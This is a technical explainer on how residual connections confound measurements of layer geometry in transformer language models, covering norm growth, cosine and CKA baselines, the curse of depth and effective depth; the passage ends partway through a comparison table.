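# Residual connections as a confound in the geometry of transformer layers

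## The residual stream and the ways its geometry is measured

A residual connection adds a neural network layer's input to its output, so that the next layer receives the sum. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have one around each of their main components. Residual connections originated in image recognition, and Huang (2026) credits them with making networks of hundreds or even thousands of layers trainable (*Muon as a Residual Connection*).

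The residual connection also complicates a popular kind of research. A transformer represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer produces a new version of that vector. Researchers compare the versions by length, angle and arrangement to infer what the layers do. They have reported, for example, that the vectors grow longer with depth and are nearly the same in neighbouring layers. But a network that keeps adding small vectors to a running total will show some of these patterns whatever the small vectors are. The residual connection is therefore a confound, a possible cause of the patterns that has nothing to do with what the network has learned.

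### How a layer changes the stream

Write h(l) for the vector that one token position holds when it reaches layer l. The layer computes something from that vector and adds the result to it:

h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l))

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues named the running vector the "residual stream" in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). It begins as the token's embedding, the vector the model stores for that token. At any depth, it equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. The vector f(h(l)) that a layer adds is the layer update, and its length divided by the length of h(l) is the update ratio, r.

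The function f consists of two sublayers, attention and an MLP. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text by taking a weighted average of vectors computed from them, so f also depends on the vectors at those positions, though the notation doesn't show this. The MLP, a small network of two matrix multiplications with a nonlinear function between them, works on each position separately. As Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) describe in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, the layer normalizes a copy of h(l), runs attention on the copy and adds the output to h(l). It then normalizes a copy of that sum, runs the MLP on the copy and adds the output to the sum. The layer update is the sum of the two sublayer outputs.

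This arrangement is called Pre-LN (pre-layer normalization), and *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) calls it the current standard. To normalize a vector, the model subtracts the mean of its entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Doubling h(l) doesn't change the result, so attention and the MLP get information about the stream's direction but not its length. The stream itself is normalized only once, just before the model's prediction. Before that, nothing in the design limits its length, and the longer the stream is, the less an update of a given length turns it.

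The original transformer and BERT, a widely studied older language model, use a different placement called Post-LN, which normalizes the sum h + f(h). This keeps the length of the stream roughly constant but does not remove the carried-over input. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) shows that the normalization splits exactly into one term for each part of the sum, and that it divides all the parts by the same number. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a third placement, found in the open models Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which normalizes both the input and the output of each sublayer. A finding about BERT's geometry need not hold for a Pre-LN model, or vice versa.

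In a network without residual connections, each layer replaces its input with h(l+1) = g(h(l)), so every layer has to reproduce whatever later layers need. In a transformer, as Elhage and colleagues point out, information persists in the stream unless some layer deletes it by writing its negative. This is only a difference in defaults, because any replacing layer g fits the residual equation if f(h) = g(h) − h. The equation alone therefore does not force neighbouring layers to resemble each other. They do so when the updates are small relative to the stream. A layer that replaced its input with a perpendicular vector of equal length would need an update ratio of about 1.4.

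### Norm, cosine, angle and CKA

The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It does not depend on the vector's direction. For example, (3, 4) and (5, 0) point in different directions, but both have norm 5.

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, computed as their dot product divided by the product of their norms. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96. It ranges from 1 for vectors in the same direction, through 0 for perpendicular vectors, to −1 for opposite ones. Vector length doesn't affect it, so (30, 40) and (4, 3) also have a similarity of 0.96. It stays the same when both vectors are rotated together, but generally changes when only one is rotated.

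Angular distance is the angle between two vectors, often divided by 180 degrees so that it runs from 0 to 1. A cosine of 0.96 corresponds to about 16 degrees, or 0.09 on that scale. Cosine and angular distance contain the same information, but angles are easier to read when cosines are close to 1, as most are for neighbouring layers. Cosines of 0.99 and 0.999 look alike, but they correspond to 8.1 and 2.6 degrees. *DepthBench* (2026), a comparison of residual designs, uses angular distance to measure the difference between layers.

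CKA, or centered kernel alignment, compares whole sets of inputs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for neural networks. Feed the model n inputs, stack their vectors at one layer as the rows of a matrix X and at another layer as the rows of Y, and subtract from each column its average. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

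where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The numerator amounts to taking the dot product of every pair of inputs at one layer and checking it against the dot product of the same pair at the other. A score of 1 means that the inputs form the same pattern in both layers, up to rotation, reflection and overall size.

Suppose one layer represents four inputs as (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The table gives both scores for some changes the next layer might make.

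| Change in the next layer | Cosine for each input | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Every vector doubles in length | 1 | 1 |
| The whole set makes a quarter turn | 0 | 1 |
| The horizontal axis stretches threefold | 1 | 0.78 |
| A quarter turn, with (10, 0) added to every vector in both layers | 0.995 | 1 |

The quarter turn and the stretch show that the two measures can disagree completely about the same layer. In the last row, a large component common to all inputs raises the cosine from 0 to almost 1 but leaves CKA unchanged, because subtracting the column averages removes that component. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note in their survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, that rotations preserve both angles and distances between inputs, uniform scaling preserves angles but changes distances, and adding a constant vector preserves distances but not angles.

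Kornblith and colleagues limited CKA's invariance to rotation and uniform scaling because a measure that ignores every invertible linear change, including uneven stretching, gives the same score to any two full-rank representations once the vectors have at least as many entries as there are inputs. Ignoring rotation makes sense when comparing two separately trained networks, whose coordinates are arbitrary, but it makes less sense inside one transformer. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the entire stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. But a rotation only between layers 10 and 11 would change the input to the later layers while their weights stayed fixed. CKA does not detect that change, a limit that Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) acknowledge for their own CKA-based measure in *The Residual Stream's Effective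 Depth*.

### Four places a pattern can come from

A property measured across layers supports a claim about learned computation only if the architecture would not have produced it anyway. If the residual stream is (3, 4) and a layer adds (−0.8, 0.6), a perpendicular vector of length 1, the new stream is (2.2, 4.6), and its cosine similarity with the old one is 0.98. If a layer instead replaced a 4,096-dimensional input with the result of multiplying it by a random matrix, the cosine would typically be around 0.016 in magnitude. A cosine of 0.98 would therefore be remarkable in a network whose layers replace their input, but in a residual network it shows only that the update was short.

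*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists this kind of error, measuring a different quantity from the one the claim is about, among the common failures of research on neural networks. When a geometric pattern appears across layers, it helps to separate four possible sources.

One is the addition itself. Layers have some similarity even if every update is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, and the lengths of the embedding and the updates determine how much. Gahtan and colleagues call this idealized result "a geometric property of accumulation", and it is the orthogonal-update baseline used below.

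Attention, the MLP and normalization also have geometric effects at random initialization. Xiong and colleagues analyze a simplified initialization in which attention gives equal weight to every position. Every token then receives the same attention output, which moves the tokens toward each other although the model has learned nothing. A layer with no residual connection would also have a CKA of 1 with its input, the maximum, if it output a randomly rotated copy of that input.

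The residual path can also produce a pattern by affecting training. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix that describes how a small change in the layer's input changes its output. For a residual layer, it equals the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of f. During training, the identity term passes an unaltered copy of the error signal back through each layer, so neighbouring layers receive similar error signals as well as similar inputs. Their weights may therefore come to resemble each other on almost any task. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) examines whether the smooth change in weights from layer to layer is an inevitable result of training or needs a specific architecture or specific data. Such a pattern is learned, since an untrained model lacks it, but it is poor evidence for any particular account of what the model computes.

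The remaining geometry comes from learned computation beyond that, and depends on what the model learned from its data. Most of the interesting claims are about this geometry. Its boundary with the effects of training through the residual path is the least clear of the three, because nearly all learning in a transformer passes through that path. The four sources also can't be treated as shares of a total, because the trained weights set the lengths of the updates, and those lengths determine how much similarity the addition produces.

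### What the controls can rule out

The easiest control is an untrained model with the same architecture and random starting weights. If it shows a pattern as strongly as the trained model does, the pattern does not require training and cannot by itself be evidence of learning, though the trained model might still have it for a different reason. If the untrained model shows the pattern less strongly, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats the difference between the two as the quantity of interest. Researchers need several random models, because the result can vary with the random weights. With 20, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Researchers also have to choose what to randomize, because randomizing the layers but keeping the trained embeddings tests something different from randomizing all the weights.

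*Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (Pandey, Singh and Mahdid, 2026) concludes that the effects it measures are "intrinsic to learned computation", because they vanish both in an untrained model and when the layers are shuffled. Neither control establishes this. A pattern that training produces through the residual path would also be absent from an untrained model. Shuffling the layers would also destroy the smoothness of a running total of random vectors, so it cannot distinguish such a total from a computation.

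An untrained model also gives the wrong value for the similarity that residual addition produces, which one may want to subtract. Under Pre-LN, the variance of the stream grows linearly with depth at the start of training and, as Kim and colleagues report, exponentially later on. The update ratios therefore differ between untrained and trained models, and so does the similarity that the addition produces. The choice of measure can matter as much. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), CKA rated the middle layers of two untrained models more alike than those of their trained versions, while a measure based on nearest neighbours gave the opposite result.

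Architectural ablation means changing the network's design and repeating the measurement. A researcher might train a network without residual connections, or scale down the carried-over part, so that h(l+1) = αh(l) + f(h(l)) with α below 1. The firmest conclusion this control offers is that a pattern that persists without the residual path cannot depend on it. If the pattern disappears, the path was necessary in some way, but the experiment does not show whether the addition mattered directly or through its effect on training. Networks without the path also tend to learn worse, and if the ablated network is a bad model, its geometry may reflect only that. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (2026) kept α above zero because full suppression degraded optimization.

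The remaining control corrects the measure without changing the model. Rescaling every vector to length 1 removes differences in norm from distances and averages. It does not change the cosine between neighbouring layers, which depends on the update ratio but not on the length of either vector. To remove the effect of the update ratio, one can compare the layer updates with each other instead of comparing the accumulated states. One can also keep the states and compute what the addition would give for updates of the measured sizes. Gahtan and colleagues build matched baselines of this kind to see which properties account for the result. The first retains the measured update sizes, the next also retains the initial state, and another version includes the measured similarity between updates.

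*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrects for a different confound. It shows that greater depth or width can inflate similarity scores, and it calibrates each score against a permutation null, the range of scores that arises by chance under random shuffling. If the shuffle breaks the pairing of inputs between two layers, it also breaks the link created by the residual connection, which carries each input's vector forward. Neighbouring layers would then easily score above the null, even without any learned computation.

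A study that measures only updates can miss what later layers receive, because those layers read the accumulated stream. Gahtan and colleagues chose to measure the states for this reason. The residual connection also affects the updates themselves. Layer 11 computes its update from nearly the same vector that layer 10 read, so two layers with similar weights will write similar updates largely because the stream has hardly changed between them.

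## How norms grow with depth and what this does to similarity

A layer can shorten the residual stream only by adding a vector that points partly against it. A vector that is perpendicular to the stream or points partly the same way makes it longer. Some growth with depth is therefore a normal result of addition. When the updates are perpendicular, the norms alone determine the cosines between layers.

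### The orthogonal-update baseline

Suppose that the stream h has norm 1 and a layer adds a perpendicular vector f of length r. By Pythagoras, the new state has norm √(1 + r²). The dot product of the old and new states is h·h + h·f, which is 1 + 0. The cosine similarity between them is therefore

cos(h, h + f) = 1 / √(1 + r²)

An update ratio of 0.1 turns the stream by 5.7 degrees (a cosine of 0.995), a ratio of 0.3 turns it by 16.7 degrees (0.958), and a ratio of 1 turns it by 45 degrees (0.707).

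Real updates are rarely exactly perpendicular to the stream. If c is the cosine between the update and the stream, and r is the update's norm divided by the stream's, the cosine similarity between the stream before and after the update is (1 + rc) / √(1 + 2rc + r²). For r below 1, this is at least √(1 − r²) for any update direction. With r = 0.1, the minimum is 0.99499, compared with 0.99504 for a perpendicular update. A short update therefore guarantees a high similarity, regardless of what the layer computes.

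Over longer gaps the baseline needs a stronger assumption: each update is perpendicular to the embedding and to all earlier updates, not only to the current state. Everything that the model adds between layer l and a later layer m is then perpendicular to h(l). The dot product of h(l) and h(m) equals the squared norm of h(l), so

cos(h(l), h(m)) = ‖h(l)‖ / ‖h(m)‖

Under the stronger assumption, the norms alone determine the cosine between every pair of layers. If each update is perpendicular only to the current state, ten updates with r = 0.3 in a plane can turn the stream by 167 degrees and bring its cosine with the starting point to −0.97, compared with the baseline value of 0.65. A stream with thousands of dimensions has room for a new perpendicular direction at every layer, and random vectors in such a space are nearly perpendicular.

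Gahtan and colleagues derive a matching baseline for CKA by assuming that the updates are independent of each other and have the same covariance across inputs. CKA between layer l and a later layer m is then l/m, the square of the baseline cosine for updates of equal length. They condense the scores for all pairs of layers into an "effective depth", which would equal the number of layers L if the layers had nothing in common and 1 if they were all identical up to rotation and scale. The baseline value is 2L/(L + 1), so a 64-layer model with such independent updates would have an effective depth of only 1.97.

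### Square-root growth and exponential growth

Under this baseline, the similarity between layers depends on how update length changes with depth. In the simplest case, all updates have the same length. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) derives the norm for a sum of independent random vectors of length 1. The squared norms add up and the cross terms average to zero, so the expected squared norm after L updates is L, and the norm is about √L. The next layer would have to write a vector of length √L to overwrite this state. If it writes another vector of length 1, the update ratio is only 1/√L. The states after 20 and 21 updates have a cosine of √(20/21), or 0.976. The cosine between consecutive states keeps rising with depth, even though the updates all have the same length.

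If the stream's norm instead grows by a constant factor g per layer, the updates must grow in proportion to it, and the update ratio r is √(g² − 1) at every depth. For growth of 4.5% per layer, r is 0.30, the cosine between neighbouring layers is 1/1.045, or 0.957, and the cosine over ten layers is 0.64.

| Type of growth | Update ratio r | Cosine with the next layer | Cosine ten layers later |
|---|---|---|---|
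| Constant updates, after layer 5 | 0.45 | 0.913 | 0.577 |
| Constant updates, after layer 20 | 0.22 | 0.976 | 0.816 |
| Constant updates, after layer 40 | 0.16 | 0.988 | 0.894 |
| 4.5% growth per layer, any depth | 0.30 | 0.957 | 0.644 |

Later layers matter less when the norm grows as the square root of depth, but under exponential growth they turn the residual stream as much as early layers do. Discussions of depth often overlook this difference and conclude from norm growth alone that later layers matter less. Faster exponential growth also lowers the similarity between adjacent layers. At 20% growth per layer, their baseline cosine is 0.83.

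Total growth doesn't distinguish the cases either. Between layers 1 and 48, constant perpendicular updates multiply the norm by 6.9, and growth of 4.5% per layer multiplies it by 7.9. Only the shape of the curve between the endpoints distinguishes them, and that shape depends on which quantity a paper plots. Many papers plot variance, which is proportional to the squared norm when the entries average zero. A straight line for variance is then a square-root curve for the norm, and norm growth of 4.5% per layer is variance growth of 9.2% per layer.

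Updates that point partly along the stream lengthen it faster but turn it less. If updates of constant size all pointed the same way as the stream, the norm would grow linearly with depth and the cosine would be 1 throughout. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, expect something close to this early in training, when layer outputs point roughly in the direction of the original embedding. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) also reports a correlation between a block's input and the update it adds to the stream. In theory, this correlation could raise the final variance by a factor on the order of the square root of the number of layers, but the observed variances did not grow that much.

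For a given growth rate, updates that point partly along the stream raise the similarity. If the norm grows by 4.5% and the updates have a cosine of 0.2 with the stream, r falls to 0.16 and the cosine between neighbours rises to 0.988. The baseline of 0.957 is therefore the minimum for that growth rate, unless the updates point partly against the stream.

### Norms in trained and untrained models

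In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from OpenAI, the norm grows almost exponentially. In 2023 measurements on dozens of prompts, it rose by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, after a steeper rise in the first few layers. In most of the other models in the same comparison, the norm also grew exponentially over long stretches of layers. It grew faster than exponentially in the smallest GPT-2 models, and it fell in the later layers of some models from the research group EleutherAI.

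Exponential growth needs an explanation because Pre-LN removes the obvious cause. In a network without normalization, a longer input gives a longer output, which makes the next input longer still. But in a Pre-LN model, attention and the MLP receive a vector of standard length however long the stream has become. If the weights were the same size in every layer, the length of each update would be bounded, and the norm could grow at most linearly. So either the later layers have larger weights, or something about the direction of the stream, such as the number of features it contains, makes their outputs longer.

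The evidence from GPT-2 XL mostly favours larger weights. In attention, the matrices that map a head's input to its output grow with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs. When the MLPs were given random inputs with the same norm at every layer, their outputs still grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 30 and 43. The direction of the real residual stream cannot explain this growth, because the inputs were random. However, none of the MLP weight matrices grows at that rate by itself. The share of active neurons does, between about layers 5 and 20, even on random inputs. But random inputs activate about four times as many neurons as real ones, so they are an imperfect substitute.

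Explanations of why training produces this growth are more speculative. The favoured one is that later layers cannot easily delete what earlier layers wrote. Erasing a vector v requires writing −v at the right length, and the normalized input contains no information about that length. Writing new material at a slightly larger scale each time is easier, and it shrinks the old material's share of the stream. If the norm grows 4.5% per layer, a component that no layer changes has 64% of its original share of the stream's length after ten layers.

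The first position in the text offers some support for this explanation. It cannot attend to any other position, so its stream is almost the same in every prompt, and training could fit an exact cancellation there. Its norm does rise steeply, level off and then fall, but this is weak evidence because the first position is unusual in other ways too. The falling norms in some EleutherAI models are harder to explain this way, because later layers would need to have learned to predict the length of the stream at ordinary positions.

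GPT-2 XL also departs from the orthogonal baseline. Its residual stream norm grows much more than it would if attention and MLP outputs of the measured sizes were perpendicular to the stream, so these outputs must point partly along it. Where the norm grows by 4.5%, the cosine similarity between neighbouring layers must therefore be above the baseline's 0.957.

Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, compared trained and untrained models on a larger scale, using more than 30 trained language models and 1,200 prompts. In the untrained models, the steps from one layer to the next have nearly equal lengths, as expected when the layers' random weights come from the same distribution and their inputs all have the same length. If equal steps are perpendicular, the norm grows as the square root of depth, which agrees with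 the linear growth of variance that Xiong and colleagues derived for the start of training. In most of the trained models, the norm instead grows by a nearly constant factor per layer. In early checkpoints, the curve of norm against depth flattens roughly like a logarithm. Over training it becomes roughly exponential, especially between layers 5 and 20.

Aubry and colleagues connect this growth to an alignment between the Jacobians of different layers. If every layer multiplied the stream by nearly the same matrix, the repeated multiplication would make it grow exponentially. This explanation has a gap for Pre-LN models, because doubling the stream h leaves the layer update f(h) unchanged, so the Jacobian of f gives zero when applied to h. The linear model in the derivation assumes that a longer stream produces a longer update, but normalization removes this feedback. The measured growth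 is still real, but it has to come from differences between the layers.

Norm growth also varies widely among trained models. *The residual growth landscape*, a small survey of 43 open models with 70 million to 4 billion parameters, divides the norm at the last layer by the norm at the first. This ratio ranges from 5 in OLMo-2 to 2,747 in Qwen3-1.7B and does not correlate with parameter count. The absolute numbers are uncertain. The survey gives 510 for GPT-2 XL, but growth of 4.5% per layer over 48 layers would give about 8, and in the 2023 measurements the norm rises from about 30 to a little over 200. The first position has a very large norm and could account for some of the difference if the survey included it. The survey also warns that its values for the same model can differ between measurement setups. The ratio does not show whether growth was exponential or whether one or two layers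 produced most of it.

### The curse of depth

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, argue that the growth of the stream makes deep Pre-LN layers ineffective. Their argument starts from the Jacobian of a sublayer, which is the identity matrix plus a product of two factors. The first factor is how strongly attention or the MLP responds to its normalized input, and the second is how strongly that input responds to the stream. Normalization divides by the stream's standard deviation σ, so the second factor is proportional to 1/σ. A small change in the stream changes the normalized input a tenth as much when σ is 10 as when σ is 1. As variance accumulates over the layers, the product shrinks and the Jacobian approaches the identity.

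To make this precise, they assume that states and weights are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. They place the growth of σ² somewhere between linear and exponential in depth. They then show that the Jacobian of the whole stack has a norm no larger than a product with one factor per layer,

1 + A/σ + B/σ²

where A and B are constants. If σ² grows exponentially, the factors approach 1 so fast that the product stays below a fixed number, however many layers the model has. They conclude that the deep layers of such a model act almost as identity maps.

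Exponential growth is hard to reconcile with constant A and B, which represent the strength of the layers' response. If that strength does not increase with depth, the updates have a limited length and the variance cannot grow exponentially. The paper's growth formula also gives slower growth: each layer multiplies σ² by about 1 + 1/σ, which adds about one half to σ, so the standard deviation grows linearly. In GPT-2 XL, where growth is exponential, the later layers respond more strongly, so A/σ need not shrink. The argument therefore applies best to models whose weights don't grow as fast as the stream, and in those models the norm grows more slowly than exponentially.

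A layer whose Jacobian is near the identity can still change the direction of its input substantially. For example, if a layer added the same long vector to every input, its Jacobian would be exactly the identity, but it could turn every state by a large angle.

Late updates seem to shrink relative to the residual stream in many trained models. Sun and colleagues report that the angular distance between layers approaches zero over the final third of LLaMA2-13B. They also find that the Jacobians in LLaMA2-7B become more diagonal with depth, and that removing deep layers reduces performance only slightly. The layer-removal result is a separate kind of evidence that needs its own controls.

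Figliolia and Millidge suggest two reasons why training does not fully compensate. First, a layer that reads a normalized input can write a longer vector only if its weights grow, and weight decay, a standard part of training, pulls weights towards zero. Second, normalization removes information about the length of each token's stream. A layer can match its output to the average length, but it will turn unusually long streams too little and unusually short ones too much.

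As a remedy, Sun and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalized input of layer l by 1/√l. It reduced variance and training loss in their models, which had 130 million to 7 billion parameters. Under the baseline, however, the scaling makes deep layers more alike when the weights are held fixed. If each layer's output shrinks in proportion to its input, then after 20 layers the stream has a length of about 1.9 and the next update a length of 0.22. This gives an r of 0.115 and a cosine of 0.993, compared with a cosine of 0.976 without the scaling. Any improvement in how the model uses its depth would therefore have to come from the way the scaling changes training.

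The evidence for such an improvement is mixed. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) applied three measures of depth use to models with LayerNorm Scaling and found no discernible benefit over the ordinary design. If anything, the scaling concentrated computation in earlier layers.

### Controlled tests from 2026

In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the argument by training Pre-LN models with 12, 16, 24 and 32 layers, tuning the learning rate for each depth and keeping the rest of the design fixed. As the number of layers increased, the variance at the last layer rose and the Jacobians moved closer to the identity.

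The paper also reports a usefulness score, which is the share of layers for which replacing the layer with the best-fitting linear map raises the model's loss by more than 10%. The score fell from 0.75 with 12 layers to 0.53 with 32. The paper's table of useful layers, 12 out of 12 and 18 out of 32, does not quite match these scores but shows the same trend. The deeper model had more useful layers in total, and its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was slightly better, at 13.47 against 13.72, though it had about two and a half times as many parameters.

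Since variance, Jacobians and usefulness all change with depth, this series alone cannot show that variance is the cause. Muhtar and colleagues therefore also changed the variance in models of a fixed depth. They used weight decay, longer training texts, grouped-query attention (in which attention heads share some of their computations), and mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token to a few of many small MLPs. Each method lowered the variance at the last layer. In the larger of two comparisons, mixture-of-experts layers cut it to about a third, and usefulness rose from 0.81 to 0.94.

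The weight-decay series is the most informative, because it shows where the relationship breaks down.

| Weight decay | Perplexity | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.63 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 15.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 14.83 | 0.81 |
| 1.0 | 15.55 | 0.69 |
| 3.0 | 773.42 | 0.63 |

Variance fell throughout, but usefulness rose and then fell. Muhtar and colleagues attribute the decline to over-dampening, in which too much regularization reduces the model's capacity. That is plausible, but it also means low variance alone does not make layers useful. The mild settings may have helped for other reasons, since weight decay and mixture-of-experts both improve models in ways unrelated to the norm of the residual stream.

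Variance at the last layer also doesn't measure how fast the stream grows relative to its own length, which is what matters for similarity. Halving the embedding and every update cuts the variance to a quarter but leaves every cosine, every update ratio and everything the layers read unchanged. The paper's theory, which Muhtar and colleagues describe as qualitative, leaves out several normalization methods and the feedback between weights and activations during training.

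### LayerRoPE and the case for a longer stream

Srivastava and Kanan (2026) argue in *LayerRoPE* that norm growth does not need correcting. They examined the normalization step's learned gains, a vector that multiplies the normalized input entry by entry. Across 16 trained models from 9 families, the gains in front of the MLP usually grow with depth, and the gain vector gradually changes direction. Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 7B were exceptions, and the gains in front of attention had no clear trend. Srivastava and Kanan interpret the pattern as a code for the layer's position in the network.

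A simpler reading is that the gains control the size of the outputs. *Learning in Compact Spaces* suggests that models use these gains to produce the large outputs needed when the residual stream has a large norm, because weight decay keeps the other weights small. Implementations often exempt the gains from weight decay, so they can grow without this penalty. This would explain the increase in size, but not the change in direction.

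LayerRoPE builds the depth trend into the model's design. It replaces the separate gains of each layer with one shared vector, which it scales by a power of the layer's index and rotates by an angle that depends on depth. The name refers to RoPE, a common method that rotates pairs of entries to mark a token's position in the text. The model applies these gains to both the input and the output of a sublayer. In training, it learned gains that shrink the inputs to deep layers and enlarge their outputs.

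LayerRoPE greatly increased the norm of the residual stream. With 1.3 billion parameters, it ended with 4 times the variance of an ordinary Pre-LN model and 14 times that of LayerNorm Scaling. Adding it to a Peri-LN model raised the variance 94-fold. It still had the lowest loss of the five methods at every size from 58 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The learning rate was tuned separately for each method up to 554 million parameters and extrapolated above that. LayerRoPE matched the loss of the largest Pre-LN model with an estimated 3.4 times less compute. It also had the lowest loss at every depth in a series of very narrow networks with up to 512 layers.

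An even more extreme case is Parcae, a language model that runs the same block of layers repeatedly. At 770 million parameters, the norm of its repeated state grew to around a billion with LayerRoPE, compared with around a thousand without it. Adding LayerRoPE also improved validation perplexity from 12.49 to 12.09.

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that large variance is harmful in itself. They fit the orthogonal-update baseline well, because larger updates in later layers both lengthen the stream and turn it further. If update length grows in proportion to depth, r after 20 layers is 0.39, compared with 0.22 for constant updates. The ratio still shrinks with depth, as it does whenever update length grows as a power of the layer index, but it starts higher.

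The experiments do not show that the longer stream caused the improvement, though. LayerRoPE also changes the layers' inputs and tolerates much higher learning rates. In an ablation with a 134-million-parameter Peri-LN model, rotating the gains without the depth-dependent scaling gave about 40% of the full improvement in loss. The main comparisons also used no weight decay, which removes one of the two obstacles that Figliolia and Millidge describe, so the advantage might differ under more typical training.

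Figliolia and Millidge take the opposite approach and also report gains. Their design, NAG, removes the part of each update that points along the stream and scales the rest to the stream's current length, so the norm no longer affects how far a layer can turn the stream. In their comparisons, ordinary models reached norms up to 120 times as large as those of NAG models and had a higher loss. The differences were largest in the deepest networks. Together, NAG and LayerRoPE suggest that the stream's absolute length matters little and that giving deep layers enough influence over its direction helps.

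### The architectural part and the learned part

Adding each layer's output to the residual stream tends to increase the norm, and with random Pre-LN layers the norm grows as the square root of depth. Neighbouring layers should therefore become more similar with depth even in an untrained network, so a rising cosine similarity in a trained model is not evidence that its late layers have learned to do less.

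The exponential growth in norm is learned. It is absent at the start of training, and it requires later layers to write longer vectors, which does not happen when all layers have random weights of the same size. The trend in the normalization gains is also learned, since the gains conventionally start at the same value in every layer. Most of the differences between trained models that share an architecture are probably learned too.

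It is less clear whether this learned growth reflects anything about language. Models may write longer vectors because they cannot delete old ones precisely. If so, the growth comes from combining a normalized input with an unnormalized stream, and training on almost any data might produce it. One could test this by training the same Pre-LN architecture on very different kinds of data and comparing the growth curves.

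*The residual growth landscape* concludes that uneven growth is a learned feature and not a defect, partly because rescaling trained models to force uniform growth made predictions worse in 8 of 9 cases. But trained layers depend on the residual stream they were trained with, so suddenly rescaling it would probably make predictions worse whether or not the original growth profile was useful. Training models with a fixed growth profile from the start would be a fairer test.

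Norms also leave part of the similarity between layers unexplained. In 15 of the 16 trained models that Gahtan and colleagues measured, the states were more alike than the baseline with equal-sized updates predicts. Using the measured update sizes instead did not close the gap in any of the 16 models, with or without the initial state. When they also included the measured similarity between updates, the baseline predicted more similarity than the states had. Most of the extra similarity therefore comes from layers that write related updates.

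## High similarity between layers

Neighbouring layers of a transformer usually have nearly the same representation, and the similarity falls as the layers get further apart. Across 16 language models, Gahtan and colleagues found that the average CKA between neighbouring layers ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. In three of the models, they also measured the rank correlation between CKA and the distance between layers. It was −0.89 in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.82 in OLMo-2-7B, but only −0.48 in Pythia-410M, so similarity does not always fall steadily with distance.

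Some researchers read the similarity as redundancy. Men and colleagues, in *ShortGPT* (2024), scored each layer by how much it changes the direction of its input and treated the lowest-scoring layers as candidates for removal. Others look for drops in similarity, which they read as boundaries between stages of processing. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports sharp drops in CKA at layers 4 and 12 of a Llama-2 chat model and treats such layers as critical. But a running total of unrelated vectors would also make adjacent layers similar, and a single unusually long update would also produce a drop.

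### Effective depth

To find out how much similarity addition alone produces, Gahtan and colleagues gave each model 10,000 passages of web text, up to 512 tokens long. At every layer they averaged the token vectors of each passage, so their CKA scores compare whole passages and not single tokens. They left out the embedding. For a model with L layers, let ρ(k) be the average CKA over all pairs of layers that are k apart. The effective depth is then

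D = L / (1 + 2 · Σ (1 − k/L) · ρ(k))

where the sum runs over k from 1 to L − 1. The formula comes from time-series statistics, where it estimates how many independent observations a correlated series is worth. Gahtan and colleagues borrow only the weighting, because the layers of a trained model don't behave like a stationary series.

The formula is simpler than it looks. There are L − k pairs of layers at distance k, so the weight 1 − k/L makes every pair count equally, and the whole expression reduces to

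D = 1 / (average CKA over all L² ordered pairs of layers)

with each layer's score of 1 with itself included. An effective depth of 1.25 therefore means an average CKA of 0.8. It does not mean that the model uses only one or two of its layers, although the name invites that reading.

The baseline of 2L/(L + 1) assumes, as before, uncorrelated updates with the same covariance matrix, Σ. After i updates, the covariance of the state is iΣ. A later state j contains the same i updates plus others that are unrelated to them, so the covariance between the two states is also iΣ. Then

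CKA(i, j) = ‖iΣ‖² / (‖iΣ‖ · ‖jΣ‖) = i/j

With three layers, the scores are 1/2 for layers 1 and 2, 1/3 for layers 1 and 3, and 2/3 for layers 2 and 3. The average over all nine ordered pairs is 2/3, which gives an effective depth of 1.5. As the number of layers grows, the average approaches 1/2 and the effective depth approaches 2.

This baseline already shows the smooth decline in similarity with distance that makes the pattern look meaningful. In a 32-layer model, the average CKA is 0.90 for neighbouring layers, 0.55 for layers eight apart, 0.32 for layers 16 apart, and 0.03 for the first and last layers. A single number such as effective depth cannot distinguish this gradual decline from real stages. A 32-layer model with identical states within each half and unrelated states across the halves would have an effective depth of 2, compared with 1.94 for the baseline. Identifying stages therefore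 requires examining the full set of pairwise scores.

### Trained models compared with the baseline

The table compares seven of the trained models with the values i/j gives for the same number of layers. The gap is how far the effective depth falls below the baseline, so a positive gap means the layers are more alike than uncorrelated updates would make them.

| Model | Layers | Neighbour CKA: baseline | Neighbour CKA: measured | Effective depth: baseline | Effective depth: measured | Gap |
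|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
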